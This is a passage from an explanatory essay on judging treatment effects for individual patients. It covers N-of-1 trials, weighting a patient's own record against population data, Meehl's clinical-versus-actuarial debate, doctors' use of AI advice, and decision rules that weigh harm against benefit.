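Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, use simulated patients to show that comparison with placebo matters because the patients who do best on the drug may do just as well on placebo, and could even be the ones who benefit least from the drug. A single comparison still can't show whether the difference would recur, because the patient may have had a bad week on the placebo.

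Let *B* be the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the drug's lasting effect between patients. Let *W* be the variance of a single comparison within one patient, due to good and bad weeks. If every patient makes one comparison, the results have a variance of *B* + *W*, and researchers can't tell how much comes from each. If patients repeat the comparison, researchers can estimate *W* from the spread of each patient's own results and subtract it from *B* + *W* to find *B*.

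Suppose a painkiller reduces pain by 2 points on average, with *B* = 4 and *W* = 36. The true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, but the results of single comparisons have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 points. Some patients will seem to benefit greatly and others to get much worse, although nine-tenths of the variance in these results is noise. Patients whose pain fell by 12 points in the first comparison would see an average reduction of only 3 points in a second.

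### What the spread of outcomes reveals

Repeated crossover trials are rare, so several teams have looked for indirect evidence in ordinary trials. If a drug has exactly the same effect on everyone, it moves all outcomes by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. In general, a person's outcome with treatment is the outcome without it plus the effect, so

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(effect) + 2Cov(Y(0), effect).

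The last term, the covariance, is positive if the treatment tends to have larger effects on people with higher untreated outcomes, and negative if it tends to have smaller effects on them. If the effect is the same for everyone, the last two terms are zero, so different variances in the treated and untreated groups are evidence that the effect varies, at least on the scale the researchers used.

Munkholm and colleagues compared the spread of depression scores between people taking antidepressants and people taking placebo, using 222 trials with a total of 61,144 patients. The ratio of the antidepressant group's standard deviation to the placebo group's was 0.98 for final scores (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.00) and 1.00 for changes in score (0.99 to 1.02). Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, analysed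 169 trials with 58,687 patients and also found a ratio very close to 1. Both teams took their trials from the same collection, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

Munkholm and colleagues conclude that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient. But equal variances don't prove equal effects. Suppose that without a drug, half of a group would score 10 and half would score 20, and that the drug raises the low scorers to 20 and lowers the high scorers to 10. The average and the variance are the same with and without the drug, yet everyone's score changes by 10 points. In the formula, Var(effect) is 100 and the covariance is −50, so the last two terms cancel.

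For antidepressants, Volkmann and colleagues put the standard deviation of improvement on placebo at 7.7 points on the Hamilton scale, a common measure of depression. If the drug's effect had a standard deviation of 6.5 points and were uncorrelated with improvement on placebo, the formula would give a ratio of about 1.3, which the data exclude. For the ratio to be 1, the two would need a correlation of about −0.42. Volkmann and colleagues think the drug's effect is unlikely to vary that much. Some negative correlation is plausible, however, because the drug can add little for a patient who would recover on placebo.

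Smaller differences between patients could still matter. If the drug's effect varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, unrelated to improvement on placebo, the ratio would be only 1.02. If those individual benefits also followed a bell curve around the average of about 2 points, a quarter of patients would gain more than 3 points, the lowest threshold for a meaningful improvement that Volkmann and colleagues cite. About 9% would do worse on the drug than on placebo.

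A wider review by Cortés, González and colleagues (2019), *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, compared how much outcomes varied in the treatment and control groups of 208 trials from across medicine. The variance differed significantly between the groups in 40 trials and was larger with treatment in 14 of them and smaller in 26. On average, the variance with treatment was 0.89 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.97). Treatments may have helped the sickest patients most, making patients more alike, or patients may have reached the end of the scale and had no room to improve.

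Cortés and colleagues infer that tailored treatment has a limited role, since four out of five trials showed no clear difference in variance. The lack of a clear difference is weak evidence about any single trial because, by their own formula for sampling error, a trial with 50 people in each group would show a significant difference only if one variance was nearly 1.8 times the other. If the treatment effect were uncorrelated with the untreated outcome, its standard deviation would have to be about 87% of that outcome's to produce that ratio.

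### An experiment on one person

An N-of-1 trial looks for a treatment's effect on one person directly. The person takes each treatment several times in random order, without knowing which is which, and records the results. SAMSON, a British trial, did this with 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects such as muscle aches. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, describe how it worked:

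1. The researchers recruited people whose symptoms had begun within two weeks of starting a statin, so that a month would be long enough for them to reappear.
2. Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty.
3. A statistician put each person's bottles in random order. Neither the participants nor the staff running the trial knew which tablets were which.
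4. Participants scored their symptoms every day on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. They could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became intolerable.
5. The researchers compared the scores in the three kinds of month and gave participants their own results.

The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. Most of the symptoms therefore came from taking a tablet and not from the statin in it. Doctors call this a nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. The researchers measured it with a nocebo ratio, the extra symptoms on placebo divided by the extra symptoms on statins:

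(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9.

The empty bottles were essential because, with only statins and placebo, nobody could have told whether the placebo was causing symptoms or the participants had them all the time. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022), in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, note that StatinWISE, a similar trial with 200 patients, had no periods with empty bottles. It found no significant difference in symptoms between statins and placebo.

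In the individual records, one participant had intense symptoms all year, with or without tablets. Another had almost none, despite having had intolerable ones on statins before. A third felt worse on tablets of either kind. Howard and colleagues mention one person whose symptoms may have come from the statin, so the average of 0.9 can't safely be used to diagnose everyone.

The researchers planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each participant, but this failed because some people had about the same symptoms on statins as without tablets, or fewer, which meant dividing by numbers near or below zero. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −62 to 67. The reported ratio of 0.90 comes from pooling everyone's scores before dividing.

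Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again, although they had not intended to restart. SAMSON had no comparison group, so it is unknown how many would have restarted without seeing their results.

Patients who experiment without a schedule can easily reach the wrong conclusion. They tend to stop the tablets when their symptoms are at their worst and restart when they feel well, so the tablets will seem to cause symptoms that come and go by themselves. Even quick relief after stopping is weak evidence that the drug was responsible. SAMSON participants' symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when they stopped a statin and 60% of those when they stopped a placebo. The same error can affect any unplanned record, including a chatbot's memory of what its user has said about a drug.

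### Real differences and lucky weeks

In *Tamsulosin Deprescribing for Lower Urinary Tract Symptoms in Older Men*, Bauer, Kenfield and colleagues (2026) used N-of-1 trials to see whether men who had taken tamsulosin for at least a year still needed it. After a week on placebo, each man spent two fortnights on the drug and two on placebo, with a week's break between treatments to let the drug leave the body. He rated his urinary symptoms every day on a scale from 0 to 35.

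Tamsulosin lowered the score by 3.0 points on average, but the estimates for individual men ranged from 10.9 points of relief to 2.1 points of worsening. Of the 30 men in the analysis, 11 showed little or no benefit, 11 a moderate benefit and 4 a strong one, while 4 dropped out in the first week because their symptoms got worse. The men had judged their own benefit poorly. Seven of the 11 with little or no benefit had said beforehand that the drug helped them "much", compared with one of the four with a strong benefit.

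These labels are less certain than they look. Bauer and colleagues put a man in the lowest group if his confidence interval included zero, but that can happen when the drug works and the evidence is weak. Each man also had only two fortnights on each treatment. If he slept badly or drank more coffee during one of them, the change in his symptoms could look like an effect of the drug, however many daily scores he recorded.

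Chance variation from week to week may explain most of the differences between participants in another recent series. Vetter, Kurth and Konigorski (2026), in *Evaluation of two easy-to-implement digital breathing interventions*, asked 76 doctors in Germany to alternate weeks with and without a breathing exercise for four weeks. The average effects on stress were only 0.18 and 0.07 points on a ten-point scale for the two exercises. Individual estimates ranged from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.1. Vetter and colleagues classified ten participants as responders because they had at least a 70% probability of a reduction of half a point or more.

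The study reported that stress fell in 31 participants and rose in 25. Only two of these 56 estimates had a 95% interval that excluded zero, one in each direction. If the exercises had done nothing for anyone, chance would have produced about three such results. Some participants may have benefited, but four weeks of data can't show which.

Repeating treatments has also revealed differences between people that chance doesn't easily explain. *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reports a Swedish trial called PHYSIC, which enrolled 280 people with mildly raised blood pressure. Each was due to take four drugs in random order and then repeat two of them, usually for about eight weeks at a time. Which drug worked best varied considerably from person to person, though the trial ruled out large differences of this kind for two pairs of drugs, one of them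 lisinopril and candesartan.

The researchers estimated that giving each person the best drug could lower systolic pressure by a further 4.4 mm Hg on average, but finding that drug by this method takes nearly a year. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment*, the plan for a newer trial, notes that many patients need several drugs at once, whereas PHYSIC tested them one at a time.

### Combining one person's record with other people's

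After a few comparisons, an adviser has two estimates of a drug's effect on a patient, the average effect in other people and the noisier average of her own results. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, combine the two by weighting each in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. As a guess about one patient, the population average has a variance of *B*, and the average of her own *n* comparisons has a variance of *W*/*n*. The weight on her own data is therefore

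*B* / (*B* + *W*/*n*),

and the rest of the weight goes to the population average.

For the painkiller, *B* is 4, *W* is 36 and the average benefit is 2 points. The table shows the results for a patient whose own comparisons average 6 points. The typical errors are standard deviations across all patients.

| Comparisons | Weight on her own data | Combined estimate | Typical error, combined | Typical error, her own data alone |
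|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 points | 2.0 | – |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 points | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4 points | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 5 points | 1.0 | 1.2 |

After three comparisons, her own record alone is a worse guide than the population average alone. After nine, the two are equally good, and combining them works better than using either alone. If each comparison takes four weeks, nine take about eight months and 27 take just over two years.

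The weighting can change the advice. Suppose another patient seems to get worse on the drug, with an average benefit of −2 points after three comparisons. His combined estimate is 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 2 = 1 point of benefit, so he should probably keep taking it if the drug has no side effects. Someone who looked only at his record would tell him to stop.

The starting point of 2 points and *B* both have to come from other people's data, because one patient's results can show how much she varies from week to week but not how much people differ from one another. The adviser must also choose whether to use data from everyone who has taken the drug or only from people who share her description, in which case the starting point is the CATE. If that description explained most of the differences between people and reduced *B* to 1, the weight on her own data after nine comparisons would fall from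 0.5 to 0.2, because people like her would be a better guide.

This method reduces the typical error across patients, but not for every patient. Suppose the drug's true benefit for one woman is 6 points, more than about 98% of people get. After nine comparisons, her combined estimate will be about 4 on average, because the formula pulls it towards the population's 2. The typical error of that estimate is 2.2 points, slightly worse than the 2.0 from her own data alone. Nobody can make an exception for her in advance, because most people whose early results look like hers have smaller true effects.

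### When a person's record is not enough

N-of-1 trials suit treatments that relieve symptoms only while the person takes them. They can't measure effects on irreversible outcomes. A patient may therefore learn from her own record that a statin doesn't make her muscles ache, and even that it lowers her cholesterol, but she still depends on trials in other people to learn whether it prevents heart attacks.

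Slow or lasting effects cause a similar problem. Hecksteden, Faude and colleagues (2018), in *How to Construct, Conduct and Analyze an Exercise Training Study?*, point out that the benefits of training take a long time to fade, so an athlete may still be fitter when the next period begins. *Response heterogeneity* raises the same concern about psychological therapies. A patient who has learned to manage her panic attacks can't unlearn that skill for a comparison period. Longer breaks help with some treatments, but they lengthen the trial and leave the patient untreated.

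A person's response to a drug can change during or after the trial. The formula treats old and new comparisons as equally relevant, so a long record may delay the discovery that a drug has stopped working. Suppose a patient's first 27 comparisons average 6 points of benefit, and the drug then loses all its effect. After nine more comparisons averaging zero, her overall average is 4.5. The formula gives that average a weight of 0.8 and still estimates a benefit of 4 points. An adviser could give recent results more weight, but the estimate would be noisier because it would rely on fewer comparisons.

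Some decisions come only once. A woman deciding whether to have a kidney removed has no earlier results that compare having the operation with not having it. Even if the adviser has decades of her medical records, *n* in the formula is zero, and the estimate is the average for whichever group the adviser chose.

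## Facts about the person that the data do not cover

A doctor sometimes knows something important about a patient that the records behind a statistic leave out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, as Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should give him almost no chance of going.

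### When a new fact should change the prediction

A 90% chance equals odds of 9 to 1. An observer who learns a new fact should divide those odds by a factor, which is how many times more common the fact is on Fridays when Glotz stays home than on Fridays when he goes out. The factors in this table are invented.

| New fact | Factor | New odds of going | New chance of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| He looks tired | 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
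| He has a cold | 6 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| He has a broken leg | 500 | 0.018 to 1 | 2% |

The observer should predict that Glotz will stay at home only if the factor is above nine. The factor for a broken leg is well above nine, but tiredness should only make the observer slightly less sure that he will go. The fact must also not be reflected in the 90% already. If that figure comes only from rainy Fridays, lowering it because of the rain counts the rain twice.

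Almost everyone has something unusual about them, but it is usually a minor fact, such as tiredness, rather than a decisive one, such as a broken leg. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who reviews its answers spots eight of the ten mistakes, but she also wrongly treats 12 of the 90 correct answers as exceptions. She overrides all 20, and the number of right answers falls from 90 to 86. She makes the results worse despite catching most of the mistakes, because a good formula makes so few. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula tended to make more changes for the worse than for the better.

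Meehl proposed testing a clinician's claim that "this one is different" by counting how often such claims had turned out right. If the clinician's record on those occasions was worse than the actuarial table's, others should ignore him. In that sense, Meehl wrote, "always the actuary will have the final word". But someone has to decide which past claims to count. A doctor may have a poor record with hunches about patients' moods and an excellent one with broken legs, and an overall success rate would hide the difference.

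### A century of comparisons

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would break the terms of their parole. He listed 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and gave each man one point for every factor he had. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess then compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. He was right about 86% of the men he expected to keep to their parole, while the psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80%. He was right about 51% of the men he expected to break it, while the psychiatrists were right about 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" about difficult cases, but Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

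Later comparisons mostly had similar results. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 of them in 2000. According to Recht, the mechanical method was at least five percentage points more accurate than clinicians in 46% of the comparisons, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review of 48 predictions found that 52% favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured clinicians.

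Recht thinks this result follows almost by definition from the way researchers keep score. Take everyone with the same record, and let *q* be the share who have the outcome. If a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p*, the average squared error is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The error is smallest when *p* equals *q*, the group's rate. A psychiatrist who raises the figure by 20 points for some of these people and lowers it by 20 for others, with no information to tell them apart, adds 0.04 to the average error.

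In the contest as Meehl defined it, both sides get the same facts, so the clinician cannot add one that the formula lacks, such as a broken leg. The contest measures how well people combine facts, but it is little evidence of how well they find new ones. Meehl also limited it to questions with a few possible answers, and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. The proof also does not guarantee that any particular formula is good, because it concerns the true rates among the people being judged, whereas a real formula relies on past rates. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well.

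### Doctors who overrule AI advice

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of computer warnings about medication, depending on the study. Many people blame badly designed warnings. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes instead that developers train AI on the overrides, because a doctor who rejects a recommendation may be drawing on knowledge of the patient. Some overrides surely do reflect such knowledge, but others come from habit or haste. Developers can't fully tell them apart by how the patient fared, because nobody sees what would have happened if the doctor had followed the recommendation.

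Recent experiments show doctors both rejecting good advice from language models and accepting bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the right answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and they kept their right answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong, so they made the two kinds of mistake at about the same rate.

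Citations made the doctors trust the model more, whether or not its advice was right. They accepted correct advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. For incorrect advice, the figures were 8% and 65%. A citation can show that a treatment works in general, but the doctor still has to judge whether it suits the patient.

AI advice seems to help in ordinary practice too. Physicians who reviewed real primary care visits for *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found 12.7% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had an AI assistant. But the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

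In a smaller study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading AI advice and made very few harmful changes. One physician rejected a suggestion to start a patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a test confirmed the diagnosis. The correction was good, but it applied a general rule of medicine and needed no special knowledge of that patient.

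Doctors can also mislead a model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that what clinicians tell an AI can make its recommendations better or worse. The system can reason from a fact an adviser adds, such as the broken leg, but if the adviser adds only an opinion, the system may repeat it and appear to confirm it.

### Judging the person and judging the type

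People sometimes say that a human expert judges the individual while a model judges only the type. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued a strong version of this view in 1942. He said that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. In his view, that delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which.

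Nobody knows all the causes, and a psychologist who thinks she recognises the pattern of a delinquent's life learned that pattern from other lives. Austin Bradford Hill, a pioneer of the clinical trial, likewise argued in 1952 that if every patient were truly unique, past patients would be no more use to the doctor than to the statistician. Doctors choose treatments based on what they have seen happen before, sometimes in only two or three cases, which is far too few to estimate reliably how often a treatment works.

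Fuller quotes Hill as saying, in the same year, that a trial shows "a group reaction", and that one can rarely work out from it exactly what a treatment will do for a particular patient. Doctors and statisticians both face this difficulty.

The doctor's advantage is that she can look at the patient, ask questions and work out what the answers imply. Fuller suggests treating the rate from a study as a starting probability and updating it with independent evidence about the patient, which is what the observer did with Glotz's leg. Even that step depends on general knowledge, because the observer may never have seen Glotz with a broken leg but knows how a broken leg affects people. A table of Fridays has no place to record the leg, but a language model has learned that knowledge from text and can draw the same conclusion once someone mentions the injury.

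### Reasoning from a cause to a single case

Causal reasoning can guide a decision even when no earlier patient has had the treatment. The adviser identifies what has gone wrong in this patient, works out what the faulty part normally does, and predicts what repairing it would change. Such predictions are often wrong. Raising "good" cholesterol, for example, did not protect the heart as expected. The reasoning is most reliable when a disease has one known cause and the treatment acts directly on it.

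The treatment of a baby in Philadelphia in 2025 came close to that ideal. Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues described the case in *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (2025). The boy had CPS1 deficiency, meaning his liver lacked a working enzyme for removing ammonia, a poison the body produces when it breaks down protein. One of his faulty genes had a single wrong letter that made his cells stop building the enzyme partway through. To correct that letter, the team designed a base editor, a molecule that changes one DNA letter into another. They packed the instructions for making it into tiny fat particles that travel to the liver.

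The boy received his first infusion when he was about seven months old and a second about three weeks later. Within seven weeks of the first, he could eat more protein and needed half his earlier dose of a drug that removes nitrogen. He had no serious side effects in that time.

The treatment was made for one person, but most of the reasons for giving it came from elsewhere.

| Part of the decision | Evidence |
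|---|---|
| Which letter to change | The boy's own DNA |
| What the missing enzyme does | Biochemistry and earlier patients |
| Whether the editor would correct the letter | Cells and mice with the same mutation |
| Whether the infusion would be safe | Monkeys, and people given similar particles for other conditions |
| What would happen without it | Other infants with the disease |

The severity of the disease, shown in the last row, made the risk reasonable. About half of babies whose CPS1 deficiency appears at birth die in early infancy, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*. The usual care is a low-protein diet, drugs, dialysis in a crisis and eventually a liver transplant, and it protects them only partly. If the disease had been mild, the same reasoning about the same letter of a baby's DNA would not have justified an untested, permanent change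 to it.

Population evidence also affects what we can conclude from the result. If half of such babies survive anyway, survival is at most twice as likely with a perfect treatment as with a useless one, and this boy's survival is weaker evidence still because he had already lived seven months. His tolerance of more protein on less medicine is stronger evidence, because a working enzyme should produce that change. A liver sample could have shown directly how many cells the editor had corrected, but the team didn't take one. They also couldn't have run an N-of-1 trial, because nobody can undo the edit for a comparison period.

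### Standard care in the wrong circumstances

Many facts that records leave out are much more ordinary than a rare mutation. When a patient's diabetes gets worse, the standard response is a stronger prescription, but that won't solve the problem if she is forgetting her pills because she is developing dementia. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, call such a prescription a contextual error, meaning a plan that is inappropriate because the doctor has overlooked the patient's circumstances or behaviour.

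For *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2010), Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver sent actors posing as patients to more than 100 doctors, who didn't know which patients were actors. The doctors gave appropriate care in 73% of visits when following the guidelines was enough, but in only 22% when the actor's circumstances made the usual care useless or harmful. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* reports that doctors who missed clues to these circumstances also tended to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit.

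The 2013 study used real patients, who carried hidden recorders into appointments with 139 trainee doctors. The researchers looked for warning signs, such as missed appointments or suddenly uncontrolled blood pressure. They found 548, and the doctors asked about only 177 of them. In 208 cases a relevant circumstance came out, sometimes because the patient volunteered it. The patient might, for example, have moved to the night shift or be unable to afford the pills. The doctors adapted their plan in 123 of these cases.

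Among cases with a known outcome, the problem later improved in 71% of those where the doctor had adapted the plan and 46% of those where the doctor had not. The gap may overstate the benefit of adapting the plan, because doctors who listen well may be better in other ways, and some circumstances are easier to deal with than others. Still, these doctors left two-thirds of the warning signs unexplored even though they were in the room with the patient, which suggests that a human adviser does not automatically learn the relevant facts about a person.

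Language models make similar mistakes. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical forums and marked their advice against points taken from physicians' replies. The best model, GPT-5.2, earned 39.2% of the marks, though newer models have since overtaken it. Between 35% and 48% of the failures came from not fitting medical knowledge to the patient's constraints. Missing knowledge also played a part, since letting models look up medical sources recovered much of the lost performance.

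LiveMedBench may understate the problem. It excluded any case in which the physician's advice contradicted published medical evidence. This removes bad advice, but it may also remove cases where a physician rightly departed from a guideline because of the patient's situation. The models also received the patient's story in writing, whereas Weiner's doctors had to ask for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models ask for missing information when advising patients on how urgently they need care. It found that many models accept a vague description without asking the question that would clarify it. Instructions to be careful made the models recommend more care, but didn't reliably help them identify when they had too little information to advise. A patient who gets early reassurance may stop talking before mentioning an important fact.

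### The right to be treated as an individual

People who object to being judged by statistics often say they have a right to be treated as individuals. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available, statistical or not. On his account, the woman who handed John Hope Franklin her coat check failed to treat him as an individual because she ignored that he wasn't in uniform. A doctor who follows a risk score after hearing something important that the score leaves out fails in the same way. So does a parole board that trusts its impression from a short interview and never opens the prisoner's file.

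A statistically trained system could in principle meet this standard, even though everything it infers about a person comes from other people's records. It would need a way to receive the relevant facts that the person or the doctor can supply, and it would have to use them properly. A calculator with nine input fields often fails to meet the standard, as does a chatbot that doesn't ask for these facts.

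*The Specific Evidence Rule* takes the opposing view that no amount of data would be enough. It is about whether courts should accept purely statistical evidence against someone. The paper argues that narrowing the comparison group to one person doesn't help, because a group of one no longer supports any general claim. A legal system that demands evidence specific to the person is therefore making a political choice to protect values such as personal autonomy, not correcting a scientific mistake. In the rodeo case, even if a court used every available statistic about Alfred, it would still be holding him responsible for what other spectators chose to do.

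The autonomy view is persuasive about blame and punishment, but less so about advice. A patient who asks whether to have an operation has no reason to resent her doctor for using other patients' results, since she wants the best odds. She can fairly complain if the doctor ignored what she told him. A prisoner the state keeps in custody because similar men reoffended has a different complaint, which he could make even if the state's data were complete.

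## Choosing between the best expected outcome and avoiding harm

Under the standard rule of statistical decision theory, a patient who cares only about recovering should take a treatment when its average effect among people who match his description (the CATE) is above zero. Critics object that this rule uses only the average effect. It doesn't distinguish a drug that saves 28 men in 100 and kills none from one that saves 49 and kills 21.

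### Why the standard rule gives the most recoveries

Suppose doctors treat some members of a group and leave the others untreated. The expected number of recoveries is then

(the sum of everyone's chances without treatment) + (the sum of the CATEs of those who get it).

The doctors' choices affect only the second sum. It is largest when they treat everyone with a positive CATE and nobody with a negative one. Dawid and Senn add that leaving some choices to chance can't improve on this. If a coin toss decided whether the man with the deadly disease got the drug, his chance of recovery would be 35%, halfway between 21% and 49%.

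The rule achieves the most recoveries by giving each patient the option with the better chance, based on the information the doctors used, so it doesn't sacrifice anyone's chances for the total. So as long as there is enough of the drug for everyone, an official who wants the most recoveries and a doctor who cares about one patient will agree.

Sometimes a trial recorded a relevant fact that the doctor doesn't know about her own patient, such as whether he carries a gene. Dawid and Senn point out that guessing won't help her, because averaging over the possible answers just gives the overall rates. She should use those rates unless she can have him tested.

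### Too few doses

When the drug is scarce, under the same formula the people with the largest CATEs are treated first. Here is an invented case with 100 doses and two groups of 100 patients.

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | CATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Group B | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Giving every dose to Group A would lead to 110 expected recoveries (90 in Group A and 20 in Group B). A lottery open to everyone would lead to 100, and giving every dose to Group B would lead to 90.

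A man in Group B gets no dose under the best policy, although the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 20% to 80%. It would save at least 60 in every 100 people like him, so he would probably gain from it. An adviser who acts only for him should try to get him a dose, while a hospital that wants the most recoveries should refuse, even if both accept every figure in the table. A lottery would give him an even chance of a dose but reduce expected recoveries by ten.

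Ranking also requires more of the data. A doctor deciding about one patient needs to know only whether the drug helps people like him on average, but to rank patients, she needs the order of the effects in the trial to hold among her own patients too. Dawid and Senn think this can be a reasonable assumption.

### Weighing the people helped against the people hurt

Mueller and Pearl start from a different ideal, treating only the people whom the drug would save. Giving the drug to patients who would recover anyway wastes it, and it kills those who would recover only without it. Since nobody knows in advance how a patient would respond, they look at the share of people the drug helps and the share it hurts. In their invented example, the trial and the survey together imply that the drug helps 49% of men and hurts 21%, while it helps 28% of women and hurts none.

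An adviser who considers it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one could treat only if

share helped > λ × share hurt,

where λ is the number of lives saved that would make up for one death caused. The share helped minus the share hurt is the CATE, so this is the same as requiring

CATE − (λ − 1) × share hurt > 0.

With λ = 1, this is the standard rule. A λ above 1 subtracts a penalty for harm. The penalty is zero for the women, so they should take the drug at any λ. For the men, λ = 2 gives 28 − 21 = 7, so they should take it too. With λ = 3, the result is 28 − 42 = −14, so they should not.

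Dawid and Senn reply that if doctors followed the rule with λ = 3, 21% of the men would recover instead of 49%. In every 100 men, the rule would prevent 21 deaths from the drug but allow 49 that the drug would have prevented. They find it hard to see how this could be ethical. The same objection applies whenever a harm-averse rule withholds a treatment that the standard rule recommends, because the untreated people would have had a better chance with the treatment.

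A defender can answer that the number of deaths isn't all that matters, since some deaths are worse than others. But Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that nobody can check by observation whether a harm-averse policy achieved its aim. λ is supposed to penalise deaths that the drug caused, but a hospital can count only total deaths, because nobody ever learns which patients the drug killed and which would have died anyway.

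The trial alone may not determine whether to treat under the harm-averse rule. Without the survey, the share of men hurt, *h*, could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. With λ = 3, the value of treating is 28 − 2*h*, which ranges from +28 to −14. An adviser who wants the best worst case should withhold the drug, because withholding scores 0 and treating might score −14. One who wants to limit regret should prescribe it, because she could lose at most 14 by treating and as much as 28 by not treating. Sarvet and Stensrud note that methods like these can keep giving different answers however much data is collected, and that the choice between them is subjective.

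### Using the same information

Mueller and Pearl's comparison of the two approaches was unfair in one respect. They used the survey to work out how many men the drug hurts, but compared their conclusion with that of a standard rule applied without the survey. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) applied both approaches to the same information in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*.

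Knowing which option a man would choose for himself is useful because, in these data, he can recover only if he gets that option. The CATE is +70 points among the men who would choose the drug and −70 among those who would avoid it. A doctor can apply the standard rule to each group separately, without considering hidden types. Each man will then get the option he would have chosen, and 70 in every 100 will recover.

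Sarvet and Stensrud also prove a general result for any trial and survey that can properly be combined. The combined data show that a treatment must hurt somebody exactly when they show that it lowers the average outcome among people who would choose it or among people who would avoid it. A standard analysis that uses people's intentions will therefore detect every harm that the other approach can prove.

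The theorem is about whether the data prove that a treatment hurts anyone. It doesn't settle how much that harm should count, which is what λ represents. If the man is unconscious and nobody knows what he would have chosen, an adviser with λ = 3 would still leave him untreated, and the standard rule would still treat him. The example is also very artificial, since its patients somehow avoid every option that would certainly kill them.

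### Two games of Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, used a simpler example to argue against giving harm extra weight. A player must use either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. Switching from the six-chamber gun, which is the status quo, lowers his risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7, so he should obviously switch.

Now suppose that saving a life counts half as much as causing a death, and that the results of the two guns are independent. The calculation has three steps:

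1. Switching saves the player if he would die with the old gun and live with the new one. The probability is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42.
2. Switching kills him if he would live with the old gun and die with the new one. The probability is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42.
3. The value of switching is ½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21.

The harm-averse player keeps the more dangerous gun whenever λ is above 6/5, so the result doesn't require an extreme aversion to harm.

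The rule also favours whichever gun he starts with. If the seven-chamber gun were the status quo, switching would save him with probability 5/42 and kill him with probability 6/42, so he should keep the safer gun. The advice depends on which option counts as doing something, even though he has to fire one of the guns. It also depends on the assumption that the two guns' outcomes are independent. If everyone who would survive the six-chamber gun would also survive the seven-chamber one, switching to the seven-chamber gun would hurt nobody and the rule would recommend it. We couldn't learn which assumption is true from any number of games, because each player fires only one gun.

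Gelman and Mikhaeil solve the problem by treating each player's survival as a matter of chance. A player then has no fixed result with the gun he doesn't fire, only a 5/6 chance of surviving with one gun and a 6/7 chance with the other. Switching to the gun with the 6/7 chance improves every player's chance of surviving by 1/42, which is still a gain when halved.

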